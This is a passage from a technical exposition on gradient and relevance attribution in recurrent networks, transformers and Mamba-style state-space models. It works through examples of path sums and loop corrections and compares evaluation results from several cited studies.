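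Finding one chain took 0.14 seconds, but scoring every chain would have taken more than 10^11 seconds, or over 3,000 years. Nobody could therefore check whether the search had found the network's heaviest chains, so the recall measures the network and the search together.

The heaviest neuron-level chain may lie outside the heaviest group, because many weak chains can together outweigh a single strong one, or because the chains in its own group can cancel. In the network with the weight of 1.2, for example, the heaviest chain enters at B_1, but the chains entering there nearly cancel. The primary chain that Lu and colleagues found in the agreement network is also a group of neuron-level chains, so we can't tell from its rank whether it contains the heaviest one.

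### Keys, queries and values

Du and colleagues used the maximum pass to find which part of an attention layer carries the strongest influence. In such a layer, each word has a query, a key and a value. The network compares one word's query with another word's key to compute how much attention to give the second word, and the second word's value is the information passed on.

They first tried the pass on a task with a predictable solution. A one-layer transformer had to decide whether the first number in a list of ten appeared again. The natural solution is to compare the first number's query with the other numbers' keys. As expected, the heaviest chain from the first number had its highest weights through the query, and the highest weight of all went through the key of the repeated number.

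Next they took 670 sentences in which at least one noun before the verb differed in number from the subject. BERT had to fill in the verb, and the output was the difference in log probability between the right and wrong forms. In the last layer, 76% of the maximum-pass gradient from the subject went through the keys. The gradient from the other noun was weaker, but most of it also went through the keys. For words in general, the heaviest chains ran mostly through skip connections in every layer.

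If the heaviest chain runs through a key, a small change to the subject affects the verb most strongly by changing where BERT attends. An LRP rule that treats attention weights as constants would delete this chain. Du and colleagues did not test the finding by cutting the chains, and they suggest only tentatively that the network needs the keys to weigh the subject against the other nouns.

The pass was also slow. Standard software doesn't let users replace addition and multiplication, so the researchers wrote their own program. Running the ordinary, maximum and entropy passes on one sentence could take several minutes, even for a six-layer BERT.

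### How spread out the chains are

Entropy summarises how evenly the weight is spread over all the chains. We divide each chain's absolute weight by the sum Z of all absolute weights, which gives fractions p that add up to 1, and compute

entropy = − sum, over all chains, of p · log₂ p

The entropy is 0 if one chain has all the weight and 3 bits if eight chains share it equally. For x_1 in the original example, two of the eight chains each have 2/9 of the weight, four have 1/9 and two have 1/18, so the entropy is 2.84 bits, about the same as for seven chains of equal weight. The second network from the first section, which gives x_1 the same score of 3, has four chains and an entropy of 1.92 bits.

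A backward pass can compute this without listing the chains. Substituting p = |g|/Z, where g is a chain's weight, gives

entropy = log₂ Z − (1/Z) · sum, over all chains, of |g| · log₂ |g|

The pass has to carry both Z and the sum on the right, so every number becomes a pair. A connection of weight w becomes (|w|, |w| · log₂ |w|). Pairs add up element by element, and the product of (a, b) and (c, d) is (ac, ad + bc), because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. In the example:

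| Neuron copies | Pair at each |
|---|---|
| A_3 and B_3 | (1, 0) |
| A_2 and B_2 | (1.5, −0.5) |
| A_1 and B_1 | (2.25, −1.5) |

The last two pairs sum to (4.5, −3), so the entropy is log₂ 4.5 + 3/4.5 = 2.84 bits.

Entropy ignores signs, so it can't show whether the chains reinforce or cancel each other. It also doesn't identify the chains. The two networks with identical neuron scores, one in which each neuron feeds itself and one in which each feeds the other, both have an entropy of 1 bit for x_1.

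Du and colleagues expected entropy to rise with task difficulty, because a harder task should require more routes through the network. They trained two-layer transformers on artificial tasks, such as checking whether a list contains certain numbers or counting how often it contains a 1. They measured difficulty by training on more and more data and adding up the errors along the way.

The results contradicted the prediction. In tasks with two possible answers, entropy fell as difficulty rose. In the counting tasks, entropy first fell and then rose. The researchers speculate that a network concentrates its computation in fewer routes as a task becomes moderately hard, then needs more routes when the task becomes very hard. They also tested BERT on sentences with one to four misleading nouns and found almost no relation between the number of these nouns and entropy among sentences of similar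 length.

The analysis had to account for length because more words create more chains. In the running example, each further timestep adds 0.92 bits of entropy as long as all ReLUs stay active, because two thirds of the absolute weight stays in the same neuron and one third crosses to the other. An input that crosses ten timesteps therefore has an entropy of 9.26 bits, although the network does the same thing at every step. A difference in entropy between sequences of different lengths mostly reflects the difference in length.

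### Cutting weak connections

Another way to reduce the number of chains is to delete nodes and connections with low scores and examine what remains. Tan and colleagues prune their relevance graphs of language models this way, using a fixed threshold for the hidden states. This requires no search, and a user can view the result as a diagram.

Deleting neuron copies with small relevance can remove chains that contribute a lot, because relevance is a net amount. In the two-neuron network, B_1 has a relevance of only −0.5, so deleting every copy whose relevance is less than 1 in absolute value removes B_1 and, with it, the chain B_1, B_2, B_3. That chain contributes 2, as much as any other chain from x_1. Without B_1, the chains from x_1 add up to 3.5 instead of 3.

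Deleting weak connections gives a different result from deleting weak neurons. B_1 passes on its influence through two connections, which carry −1.5 and 1. A threshold of 1 for connections would keep both, although the same threshold for neurons would delete B_1.

Tan and colleagues first sum the relevance of all the numbers in a hidden state, then optionally divide selected parts of the graph into neurons. This makes inputs of thousands of words manageable. But positive and negative relevance within a state can cancel before the threshold applies, so the method can drop a state that strong chains pass through.

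Absolute sums would be a safer criterion. A forward and a backward pass with absolute weights give the total absolute weight of the chains through each neuron. For B_1 this total is 2.25 out of 4.5, so a threshold on it would keep the neuron. The graph would be larger, though, because neurons whose chains almost entirely cancel would also remain.

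## Recurrences whose chains can be summed in closed form

The sums so far cover a finite number of chains, because every sequence had a last timestep. Some networks hold one input fixed while their units feed each other until the values settle. A chain can then go round a loop any number of times, so there are infinitely many chains. Their total can still be finite, and if the connections are linear, inverting one matrix gives it exactly.

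### Adding up an endless loop

Suppose unit P feeds unit Q with weight 0.5, and Q feeds P with weight 0.4. A change in P reaches Q directly with weight 0.5, after one trip round the loop with weight 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, after two trips with weight 0.02, and so on. Each trip multiplies the weight by 0.2, so the total is 0.5/(1 − 0.2) = 0.625. Stopping the sum after one trip would give 0.6.

For larger graphs, let A be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the weight from unit j to unit i. The entries of A² add up all chains of two steps, those of A³ all chains of three steps, and so on. The sum over all chains is

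S = I + A + A² + A³ + …

where the identity matrix I stands for chains of no steps. Multiplying S by A gives the same series without its first term, so AS = S − I, and therefore S = (I − A)^(−1). For P and Q, this inverse is [[1.25, 0.5], [0.625, 1.25]], which contains the 0.625 found above.

The series converges only if every eigenvalue of A is below 1 in modulus. For P and Q the eigenvalues are ±0.447. If we raise the feedback weight from 0.4 to 2.5, each trip around the loop multiplies the weight by 1.25 and the sum grows without bound, but the formula still gives 0.5/(1 − 1.25) = −2. This value describes an unstable balance point, which the units would move away from after the slightest disturbance. We should check the eigenvalues before treating an inverse as a sum of chains.

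A sum over chains can converge even when it involves unlimited cancellation. When we multiplied the recurrent weights of the two-neuron network by 0.8, the net sum shrank toward zero with distance while the absolute sum grew without bound. Without the ReLUs, the chains from a constant input to the output have a total of 2, but their absolute weights have an infinite sum. Reordering the terms of such a series can change its total to any number. The right derivative is 2 because the network adds the chains in order of length as time passes.

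### Equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network applies the same layer to the same input until its state stops changing, and computes its output from that settled state h*. The state satisfies h* = f(h*, x). If x changes slightly, h* changes for two reasons, because the input acts on it directly and because the state acts on itself:

dh* = J · dh* + U · dx

J holds the local derivatives from the state to itself, and U holds those from the input to the state. Solving for dh* gives dh*/dx = (I − J)^(−1) · U, which is again the sum over all chains.

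We can try this on the two-neuron network by halving its recurrent weights and holding the input at 1. The neurons settle at A = 0.8 and B = 2.4, with both ReLUs active, so the output A + B is 3.2. The inverse of I − J is [[1.6, −0.8], [0.8, 1.6]]. Its entries sum to 3.2, which is the derivative of the output with respect to the input. Because the input is 1, this is also the input's gradient-times-input score.

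Adding the chains in order of length gives partial sums of 2, 3, 3.375 and 3.4375, which then fall towards 3.2. Stopping early can therefore overestimate or underestimate the total. Replacing J with |J| gives an absolute sum of 8, so the positive chains add up to 5.6 and the negative ones to −2.4.

The sum over chains that stay inside a group of neurons also has a closed form, which we get by deleting every unit outside the group before inverting. The chains that stay in neuron A sum to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and so do those that stay in neuron B. All chains together sum to 3.2, so the chains that visit both neurons sum to 3.2 − 2 − 2 = −0.8.

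For a large network, we don't need to compute the whole inverse. We can instead solve v = Jᵀv + g for the vector v, where g holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the settled state and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. We do this by repeatedly substituting the latest v into the right side, and each substitution adds chains one step longer. Because J depends only on the settled state, this backward calculation doesn't need a record of earlier states, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of forward steps.

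The chains in this sum come from the equation and describe repeated passes through its loop. If a faster solver found the settled state, the computer did not run those passes.

The local derivatives must also come from the settled state. With the recurrent weights scaled by 0.8 and the ReLUs restored, neuron A switches off before the network settles. Neuron B then feeds only itself, so the derivative is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 instead of 2, its value without ReLUs.

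### Simple paths with loop corrections

Like the backward pass, the inverse gives totals and no list of chains. We can get a finite list by grouping the chains according to simple paths, which are routes that visit no unit twice. Mason's gain formula, which Samuel Mason derived for feedback systems in the 1950s, gives the total weight between two units as

total = sum, over all simple paths, of (path weight × Δ_path) / Δ

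Here Δ is 1, minus the weights of all loops, plus the products of all pairs of loops that share no unit, minus the products of all such triples, and so on. Δ_path is the same quantity for the units that are not on the path. For P and Q there is one path of weight 0.5 and one loop of weight 0.2, so the total is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

The halved two-neuron network has three loops. Each neuron feeds itself with weight 0.5, and the loop from A to B and back has weight 0.25 × (−0.25) = −0.0625. Only the two self-loops share no neuron, so Δ = 1 − (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.0625) + 0.25 = 0.3125. The infinitely many chains from the input then fall into four groups:

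| Simple path | Weight without loops | Weight with loops |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| B, then A | −0.25 | −0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1.6 |

The last column sums to 3.2. This is a path-sum attribution. The first group totals 1.6, whereas the chains that never leave A sum to 2. The totals differ because the group also includes chains that go from A to B and return, which belong there because removing the loop leaves only A.

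Giscard, Thwaite and Jaksch (2011), in *Evaluating Matrix Functions by Resummations on Graphs*, compute such totals by giving each unit on a simple path its own correction. The first unit's correction covers all the loops that start and end there. The rest of the chain doesn't revisit that unit, so they delete it from the graph before computing the next unit's correction, which ensures that each chain is counted exactly once.

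For the path from A to B, the correction at A is 1/(1 − 0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6. The 0.5 is the weight of A's self-loop. The 0.125 comes from trips through B and back to A, which have a weight of −0.0625 that B's self-loop doubles to −0.125. With A deleted, the correction at B is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The path's total is 1.6 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.8, as in the table.

The method also works if each node of the graph is a group of units and each weight is a matrix. There are 15 ways to group a four-by-four matrix like this. In a recurrent network, we could make each layer a node and see only how influence moves between layers. If the groups form a tree, one simple path connects any two of them, and Giscard and colleagues show that the computation needed to find the total between them grows moderately with the size of the tree. For the loops at one node, the computation is proportional to the number of nodes.

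Loop corrections replace an infinite list of chains with a finite list of simple paths, but in a densely connected graph that list is still far too long, because it grows factorially with the number of units. With 12 fully connected units, there are 9,864,101 simple paths between any two of them, whereas computing the inverse takes on the order of 12³ = 1,728 operations.

Giscard and colleagues suggest leaving out some paths or corrections in such cases. In one example, they computed part of a matrix exponential by summing the self-loops exactly and keeping only three terms of the remaining series. The largest error was about 0.0025. They leave open how accurate such shortcuts are in general.

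### Total influence in attribution graphs

The same inverse is useful for graphs without loops, where it sums a finite number of chains. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use it to decide which parts of a language model's computation to display. They replace the model's feedforward layers with trained units called features, which often respond to a recognisable concept. The strength of each connection in the resulting attribution graph is the source's activation multiplied by its weight to the target. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.

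To rank the features, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every connection and divide by the total entering the same target, so that the shares entering each feature sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every feature on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

Connections run only forward through the model, so the powers of A become zero beyond the longest chain and the series always ends. The researchers then weight the possible next tokens by their probabilities and keep the features that account for about 80% of the influence on those tokens.

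We can apply this measure to the original two-neuron network over three timesteps. A_3 receives 2, −2 and 1 from A_2, B_2 and x_3, which become shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Continuing backwards gives:

| | A_1 | B_1 | A_2 | B_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP relevance | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The previous section's relevance threshold of 1 deleted B_1, but B_1 has a larger influence than A_1. Pruning by influence is therefore much less likely than pruning by relevance to delete a neuron like B_1.

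However, the shares still understate some cancelling chains. B_2 contributes 4 to B_3 and −2 to A_3, a ratio of two to one in magnitude, but the influence that reaches B_2 through B_3 is ten times the influence through A_3. This is because A_3 has a net value of only 1, so it receives only a seventh of the influence, no matter how large the contributions that cancelled there were.

The graph omits some chains. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns constant, so the graph leaves out any influence a word has by changing where the model attends. In a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly through attention. Chains also stop at the graph's error nodes, which represent what the features fail to reproduce, because these nodes have no incoming connections.

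Ameisen and colleagues checked the measure by removing features one at a time on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They point out that when attention is held constant, such experiments are almost certain to confirm direct effects, so testing the later effects is more informative.

### State-space models

A state-space model keeps the last timestep but restricts who feeds whom. Its state is a set of memory cells with a linear update:

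h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + b_t · x_t

y_t = c_t · h_t

In Mamba, the best-known such model, every cell has its own decay factor a_t, which multiplies the old value. According to *LongMamba* (2025), these factors always lie between 0 and 1. Each cell feeds only its own copy at the next timestep. If we treat a, b and c as fixed numbers, x_j has exactly one chain to y_i through each cell, however many timesteps lie between them:

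chain weight = c_i · a_i · a_(i−1) · … · a_(j+1) · b_j

Suppose two cells have constant decay factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and b and c are 1. With the usual inputs of 2, 1 and 1, the output after three timesteps is 5.52:

| Input | Chain through the first cell | Chain through the second cell | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 2.12 |
| x_2 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| x_3 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

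There are six chains instead of 14. No chain changes cells, so each cell's score for one input is the score of a single chain. Linear attribution and path-sum attribution therefore give the same numbers, and chains cannot cancel within a cell's score. For x_1, the cells' scores are 0.5 and 1.62 in every slice.

A change of coordinates can produce such a short list of chains even for a fully connected linear network. While all the ReLUs in the two-neuron network are active, we can rewrite its state as two mixtures of A and B that each feed only themselves, with complex decay factors 1 + 0.5i and 1 − 0.5i. The eight chains from x_1 become two, with weights 0.75 + i and 0.75 − i, which again sum to 1.5. But resetting either mixture changes both neurons, so the two chains don't show what A and B do separately. The rewriting also requires the same matrix at every timestep, so it generally fails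 if some ReLUs switch off along the way.

### What brings the other chains back

Mamba computes its decay factors, along with b and c, from the current input, so that it can keep some words and forget others. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) gives the formulas. The decay factor is exp(Δ_t · A), where A is a negative constant and Δ_t is a positive number that also multiplies the incoming signal. A large Δ_t therefore lets in more of the current word and discards more of the old state.

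This gives an input a second way to act. Take the single memory cell from the section on relevance propagation, which receives 2, 1 and 1 with decay factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and ends at 2.6. Suppose a unit increase in x_2 or x_3 lowers the decay factor at its own timestep by 0.3. The scores are then:

| Input | Decay factors treated as constants | All chains included |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
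| x_2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| x_3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 1.52 |

For x_3, the direct chain has weight 1. The chain through the decay factor has weight −0.3 × 2 = −0.6, because the cell's value was 2 at the time. Leaving out chains through the decay factor restores completeness but overstates how sensitive the output is to x_2 and x_3.

These extra chains don't multiply over time within one layer. A Mamba layer computes its decay factors from its current input, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state. A chain in Mamba can enter a cell through the cell's decay factor, but it can't go from that cell to a later decay factor in the same layer.

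Stacking layers increases the number of chains, because the connections between layers mix the channels. A channel is one number of the layer's input, with its own memory cells. A chain can stay in a first-layer cell for several timesteps, move to any second-layer cell, stay there, and so on. Suppose every cell feeds every cell of the next layer, and a, b and c are fixed. Two layers of two cells then give 4k chains over k timesteps. For ten timesteps that is 40 chains, compared with 1,024 in the fully connected two-neuron network. Adding a third layer of two cells raises the ten-timestep count to 440.

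With L layers, the count grows like k to the power L − 1, which is much slower than exponential in k but exponential in the number of layers. With 24 layers and ten timesteps, there are about 28 million ways to time the moves between layers, even before we choose any cells. We can therefore list the chains over long sequences in a shallow state-space model, but a deep one again has too many.

### Hidden attention

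Ali and colleagues arrange the chain weights of one channel in a matrix, with a row for each output position and a column for each input position. Each entry is the sum of the chains through that channel's cells. They call the matrix hidden attention because it has the same layout as a transformer's attention matrix. Each channel has its own matrix, so Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a small vision model with 384 channels per layer, has far more matrices per layer than a comparable transformer with three attention heads.

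*Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), which uses a Vision Mamba model, presents these extra matrices as a way to trace the influence between tokens in finer detail. The matrices do provide that detail when viewed separately. To combine layers, however, Ali and colleagues average the matrices over all channels, add the identity matrix for the skip connections, and multiply the results across layers. This rollout method does not account for which channels feed which. The product of the averages is positive even if the only channel that passes a signal in one layer has no connection to the only channel that passes it in the next.

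Rollout also omits every chain that acts through a decay factor, an input or output factor, or the gate that multiplies each layer's output. A second method, Mamba-Attribution, recovers some of these chains by multiplying the averaged matrix by the averaged gradient of the layer's output. The gradient lets it explain a particular class, but it loses inhibition because it keeps only the positive results.

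Mamba-Attribution and rollout each did better on one of two tests. Ali and colleagues blacked out parts of images and measured the area under the curve of the model's accuracy. When they began with the most relevant parts, Mamba-Attribution scored 16.6% and rollout 18.8%, where lower is better. When they began with the least relevant parts, Mamba-Attribution scored 39.6% and rollout 41.9%, where higher is better.

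### Relevance propagation for Mamba

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapt relevance propagation to the whole model. They start from gradient-times-input and find three operations where the total relevance changes. In SiLU, an activation function that multiplies its input x by a logistic function of x, they treat the logistic factor as a constant. In the state-space layer, they treat the decay, input and output factors as constants, which locally turns the layer into a model with a fixed recurrence. At the gate after that layer, they split the relevance equally between the two factors.

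MambaLRP removes all chains through the decay, input and output factors, but keeps those through the gate at half weight. A word therefore gets no relevance for making the model forget earlier text. The method keeps the mixing between channels, which rollout averages away, and takes about as long as gradient-times-input because it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the methods on an image classifier, Vim-S, by altering image regions in order of relevance. The score is the area between two curves, one for starting with the least relevant regions and one for starting with the most relevant, so higher is better:

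| Method | Chains through the decay factors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | kept | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | kept and averaged | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | removed | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | partly removed | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP without its state-space rule | kept | 0.144 |
| MambaLRP | removed | 4.715 |

Omitting the state-space rule lowered the score far more than omitting either of the other two rules. The score was 4.022 without the gate rule and 4.618 without the SiLU rule. On movie reviews, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, the score was 1.978 with the full method and 0.577 without the state-space rule.

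Removing real chains improves the scores in this test, which makes large changes to the input. The slope of a decay factor can predict the effects of such changes poorly. In the single-cell example, the slope predicts that setting x_3 to zero will raise the decay factor from 0.8 to 1.1, but the factor has to stay below 1. If it rises to 0.9, the output falls by 0.8. Treating the decay factor as constant gives a predicted fall of 1, which is closer than the 0.4 predicted by the exact derivative. The test therefore supports using MambaLRP to rank inputs by the effect of removing them, but it doesn't show that the missing chains are unimportant.

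Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to measure how far back in the text Mamba-130M's predictions depend on earlier tokens. They had the model continue 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens and recorded the ten most relevant tokens for each new word. Most were near the end, but some came from throughout the document. Apart from short steps through convolutions, every chain from a distant token has to pass through memory cells the whole way. A decay factor of 0.999 would leave 0.03% of a signal after 8,000 timesteps, while 0.9999 would leave 45%. Some cells therefore probably keep their contents almost unchanged over very long stretches.

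### xLSTM and looped transformers

The xLSTM, a newer version of the LSTM, has two kinds of layer, the mLSTM and the sLSTM. The mLSTM layer computes its gates from the current input alone, and each entry of its memory feeds only itself, so the number of chains within the layer doesn't grow over time. In the sLSTM layer, the gates and the new memory content also depend on the previous hidden state, so chains can move between cells at every timestep and their number again grows exponentially.

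A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times. The weights are the same in every run, but the local derivatives usually differ because the attention patterns and activations change with the state. We therefore can't sum the chains with powers of one matrix J. An ordinary backward pass still gives the total, using the derivatives from each run.

If the state settles, so do the local derivatives, and the equilibrium formula applies. The derivative then depends on whether the block receives the input again each time it runs. In the halved two-neuron network, a constant input has a derivative of 3.2. If the input entered only at the first of ten timesteps, neuron A would switch off at the third, and the derivative would be about 0.0034 by the tenth and approach zero with further steps. If a looped model's state always settles at the same point wherever it starts, that state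 can depend on the input in the long run only if the model keeps receiving the input.

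## How the tractable scores fare when the answer is known

If an attribution method gives a high score to an odd word, either the method is wrong or the network does rely on that word. With most trained networks we can't tell which. Researchers have therefore tested the methods on tasks where they know in advance which inputs should matter. The main tests on recurrent networks date from 2018 to 2020, when LSTMs were still common in language processing.

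### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Each timestep supplies a pair of values, one of which is zero. The two relevant numbers appear in the first position of their pairs, and the irrelevant numbers appear in the second. If the output is the first relevant number minus the second, the correct scores are the first number, the negative of the second, and zero for every other input.

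They trained 50 networks for each task. On addition, four methods were almost perfect: gradient-times-input, contextual decomposition, LRP with all relevance going to the signal, and occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records the change in the output. On subtraction, only two of them still worked:

| Method | Correlation with first number (ideal 1) | Correlation with second number (ideal −1) | Share of scores at the right timesteps |
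|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42% |

Subtraction is harder because the network must use its gates to track which number came first. Contextual decomposition's failure fits the suspicion that saturated gates make it inaccurate. Arras and colleagues attribute occlusion's failure to unfamiliar inputs, since every training input contained two relevant numbers. Blanking an irrelevant timestep also creates an unfamiliar input, because every timestep in training had a non-zero value. This may be why three quarters of occlusion's scores fell on irrelevant timesteps. LRP with an equal split failed even on addition, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.51.

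The test is easy for gradients in one respect, because the correct output is linear in the two numbers, with derivatives of exactly 1 and −1. A network that has learned the task well will usually have nearly the right gradient. For this reason, Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient.

### Removing words from reviews

The same researchers also tested the methods on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Here nobody knows the right scores, so they removed up to three words per sentence and measured the change in accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring words should spoil correct predictions, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should repair wrong predictions. On their scale, 0 is the effect of removing random words, and 100 is the effect of following occlusion scores based on the class probability:

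| Method | Highest scores removed first | Lowest scores removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient-times-input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

Contextual decomposition did well on this deletion test despite failing at subtraction, while gradient-times-input did much worse than it had on subtraction. A deletion test and a test with known scores can therefore rank the same methods differently. The method whose result is set to 100 here also works by removing words, which gives it a built-in advantage. Neither table includes integrated gradients, which Arras and colleagues left out, citing earlier comparisons in which it had done worse.

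### Joined documents and the subject of a verb

Removing words also produces broken sentences, which may affect a network in ways unrelated to the missing words. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, designed two tests that avoid this problem.

In the first test, they shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time, and had a network classify each result. A method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from a document of the predicted class. They preferred this to human judgments because a network may use clues that people would ignore. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurred 13 times in their newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so it is useful evidence for that topic.

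The second test uses networks that predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. When the prediction is correct, the top word should be the subject. The results for LSTMs and GRUs were:

| Method | Reviews, LSTM | Topics, LSTM | Topics, GRU | Subject, LSTM | Subject, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
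| Gradient-times-input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Integrated gradients improved on gradient-times-input when locating the subject, but hardly at all when an LSTM sorted documents by topic. Poerner and colleagues had expected averaging the gradients to fix the saturation in the topic task, and suspect that the 50 points they averaged over were too few.

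LIMSSE, the paper's own method, fits a simple linear model to the network's output on short excerpts of the text. On the LSTM, it scored highest for topics, at 0.83, but only 0.67 for the subject. Its excerpts contain at most six words, so they often miss a distant subject. A method that works well on local clues may therefore be a poor choice for long dependencies, which are the main reason to use a recurrent network.

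The answers treated as correct in both tests are approximate. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is as good a clue to the plural verb as the subject, "events". Poerner and colleagues argue that such errors make the absolute figures unreliable but still allow comparisons between methods. Each test also checks only the highest-scoring word, and neither included contextual decomposition.

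### LSTMs with weights set by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set every weight of four LSTMs by hand, so what each network does is known. All four solve their tasks perfectly. One decides whether a string has more a's than b's. Two look for certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a followed at any distance by a b. One of these keeps counts in its cells, and the other imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. The fourth LSTM reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket comes next.

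| Network | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | LRP, all to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More a's than b's | as expected | as expected | zero for some letters |
| Letter pairs, counting | misses repeated letters | mostly as expected | misses the first letter of a pair |
| Letter pairs, automaton | last letter only | erratic | last letter only |
| Brackets | all zero | all zero | finds the matching bracket |

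Saturation explains most of the gradient failures. In the bracket network, the candidate for the top of the stack is tanh(m·u), where m is large and |u| is at least 1. The slope of tanh there is practically zero, so gradient-times-input is too.

Integrated gradients should avoid this problem, but only if it samples the part of the integration line where the output changes. If the stack holds four brackets and m is 50, the value Hao used in the other networks, the candidate for an opening bracket is about tanh(800α) at point α on the line. It reaches 99% of its final value within the first 0.33% of the line. With a hundred evenly spaced points, the first would be at 1%, after the rise, so the scores would be close to zero. A completeness check should reveal the error.

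LRP uses f(z)/z instead of the slope, so a saturated tanh doesn't block it, but it has trouble when a cell holds zero. In the first network, each a adds 0.46 to the cell and each b subtracts 0.46. For the string aabbb, the cell goes through 0.46, 0.92, 0.46, 0 and −0.46. The final −0.46 is the previous value, 0, plus the last b's −0.46, so the last b receives all the relevance and the other four letters receive none, although each changed the count. In the exact formula, the zero would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, but the stabiliser makes the result zero.

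Hao tested this explanation by making the gates less saturated, so that the cell no longer returned exactly to zero. With gates at 0.982, LRP left such letters blank in 0.2% of strings, but the network's accuracy fell to 90.1%. With gates closer to 1, accuracy returned to 100% and 42.1% of strings had blanks. In the most saturated version, 99.8% of strings had them.

The automaton network clears its cell at every step, so earlier letters can affect the output only through the next step's gates and candidate. LRP gives the gates no relevance, and the saturated units have almost no slope. Hao measured the consequences by deleting the highest-scoring letters, and recomputing the scores each time, until no pair remained. These strings stay valid when letters are removed, so the test avoids the problem of broken sentences. The percentage of letters deleted was as follows, with lower figures being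 better:

| Order of deletion | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient-times-input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Both networks give the same answer for every string, so the difference between the columns comes from how they compute it. Since we usually don't know how a trained network computes its answer, we can't tell in advance which column applies.

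Hao's gates are much more saturated than those of a trained network need to be, so these failures show that the methods can fail, but not how often they do. The expected scores are also debatable. In aacb, removing either a leaves the pair intact, so zero is the correct score for each a if the score measures the effect of removing one letter. Integrated gradients weakens both a's together, which probably explains its good result on the counting network.

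### Tests on state-space models and time series

For state-space models, the order of the methods has mostly stayed the same. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on short medical biographies and measured deletion scores of −1.43 for gradient-times-input, 1.94 for integrated gradients and 7.08 for MambaLRP. Random scores gave −0.04, so gradient-times-input did worse than random. They also hid a passkey among repeated sentences and checked whether the tokens scored as most relevant were those of the passkey. MambaLRP found the passkey, but they did not report this test for any other method in the main comparison.

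Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint, tested two sizes of VMamba, which scans images in four directions. They used the same kind of deletion score as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, with an average colour in place of the removed pixels:

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, average-colour baseline | 0.42 | 0.49 |
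| Integrated gradients, four noise baselines | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

Changing the baseline made integrated gradients score five or six times as high. MambaLRP's lead also depends on using LRP's γ rule in the convolution layers, which has nothing to do with recurrence. On the images used to choose settings for VMamba-T, MambaLRP scored 3.85 with the rule and 1.89 without it, while integrated gradients with noise baselines scored 2.52.

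Removing chains through the decay factors improved the scores earlier, but MambaLIFT keeps those chains and still outperforms MambaLRP. It uses the actual changes from a reference input instead of slopes. If two factors rise from 1 to 3, their product rises by 8, and MambaLIFT gives each factor 4. Using the slopes at the actual values would give each 6. MambaLIFT's advantage suggests that slopes, rather than the chains themselves, hurt the scores. But the advantage is small, and on VMamba-B it was no longer distinguishable from zero when Kakati and Puhan blurred the pixels instead.

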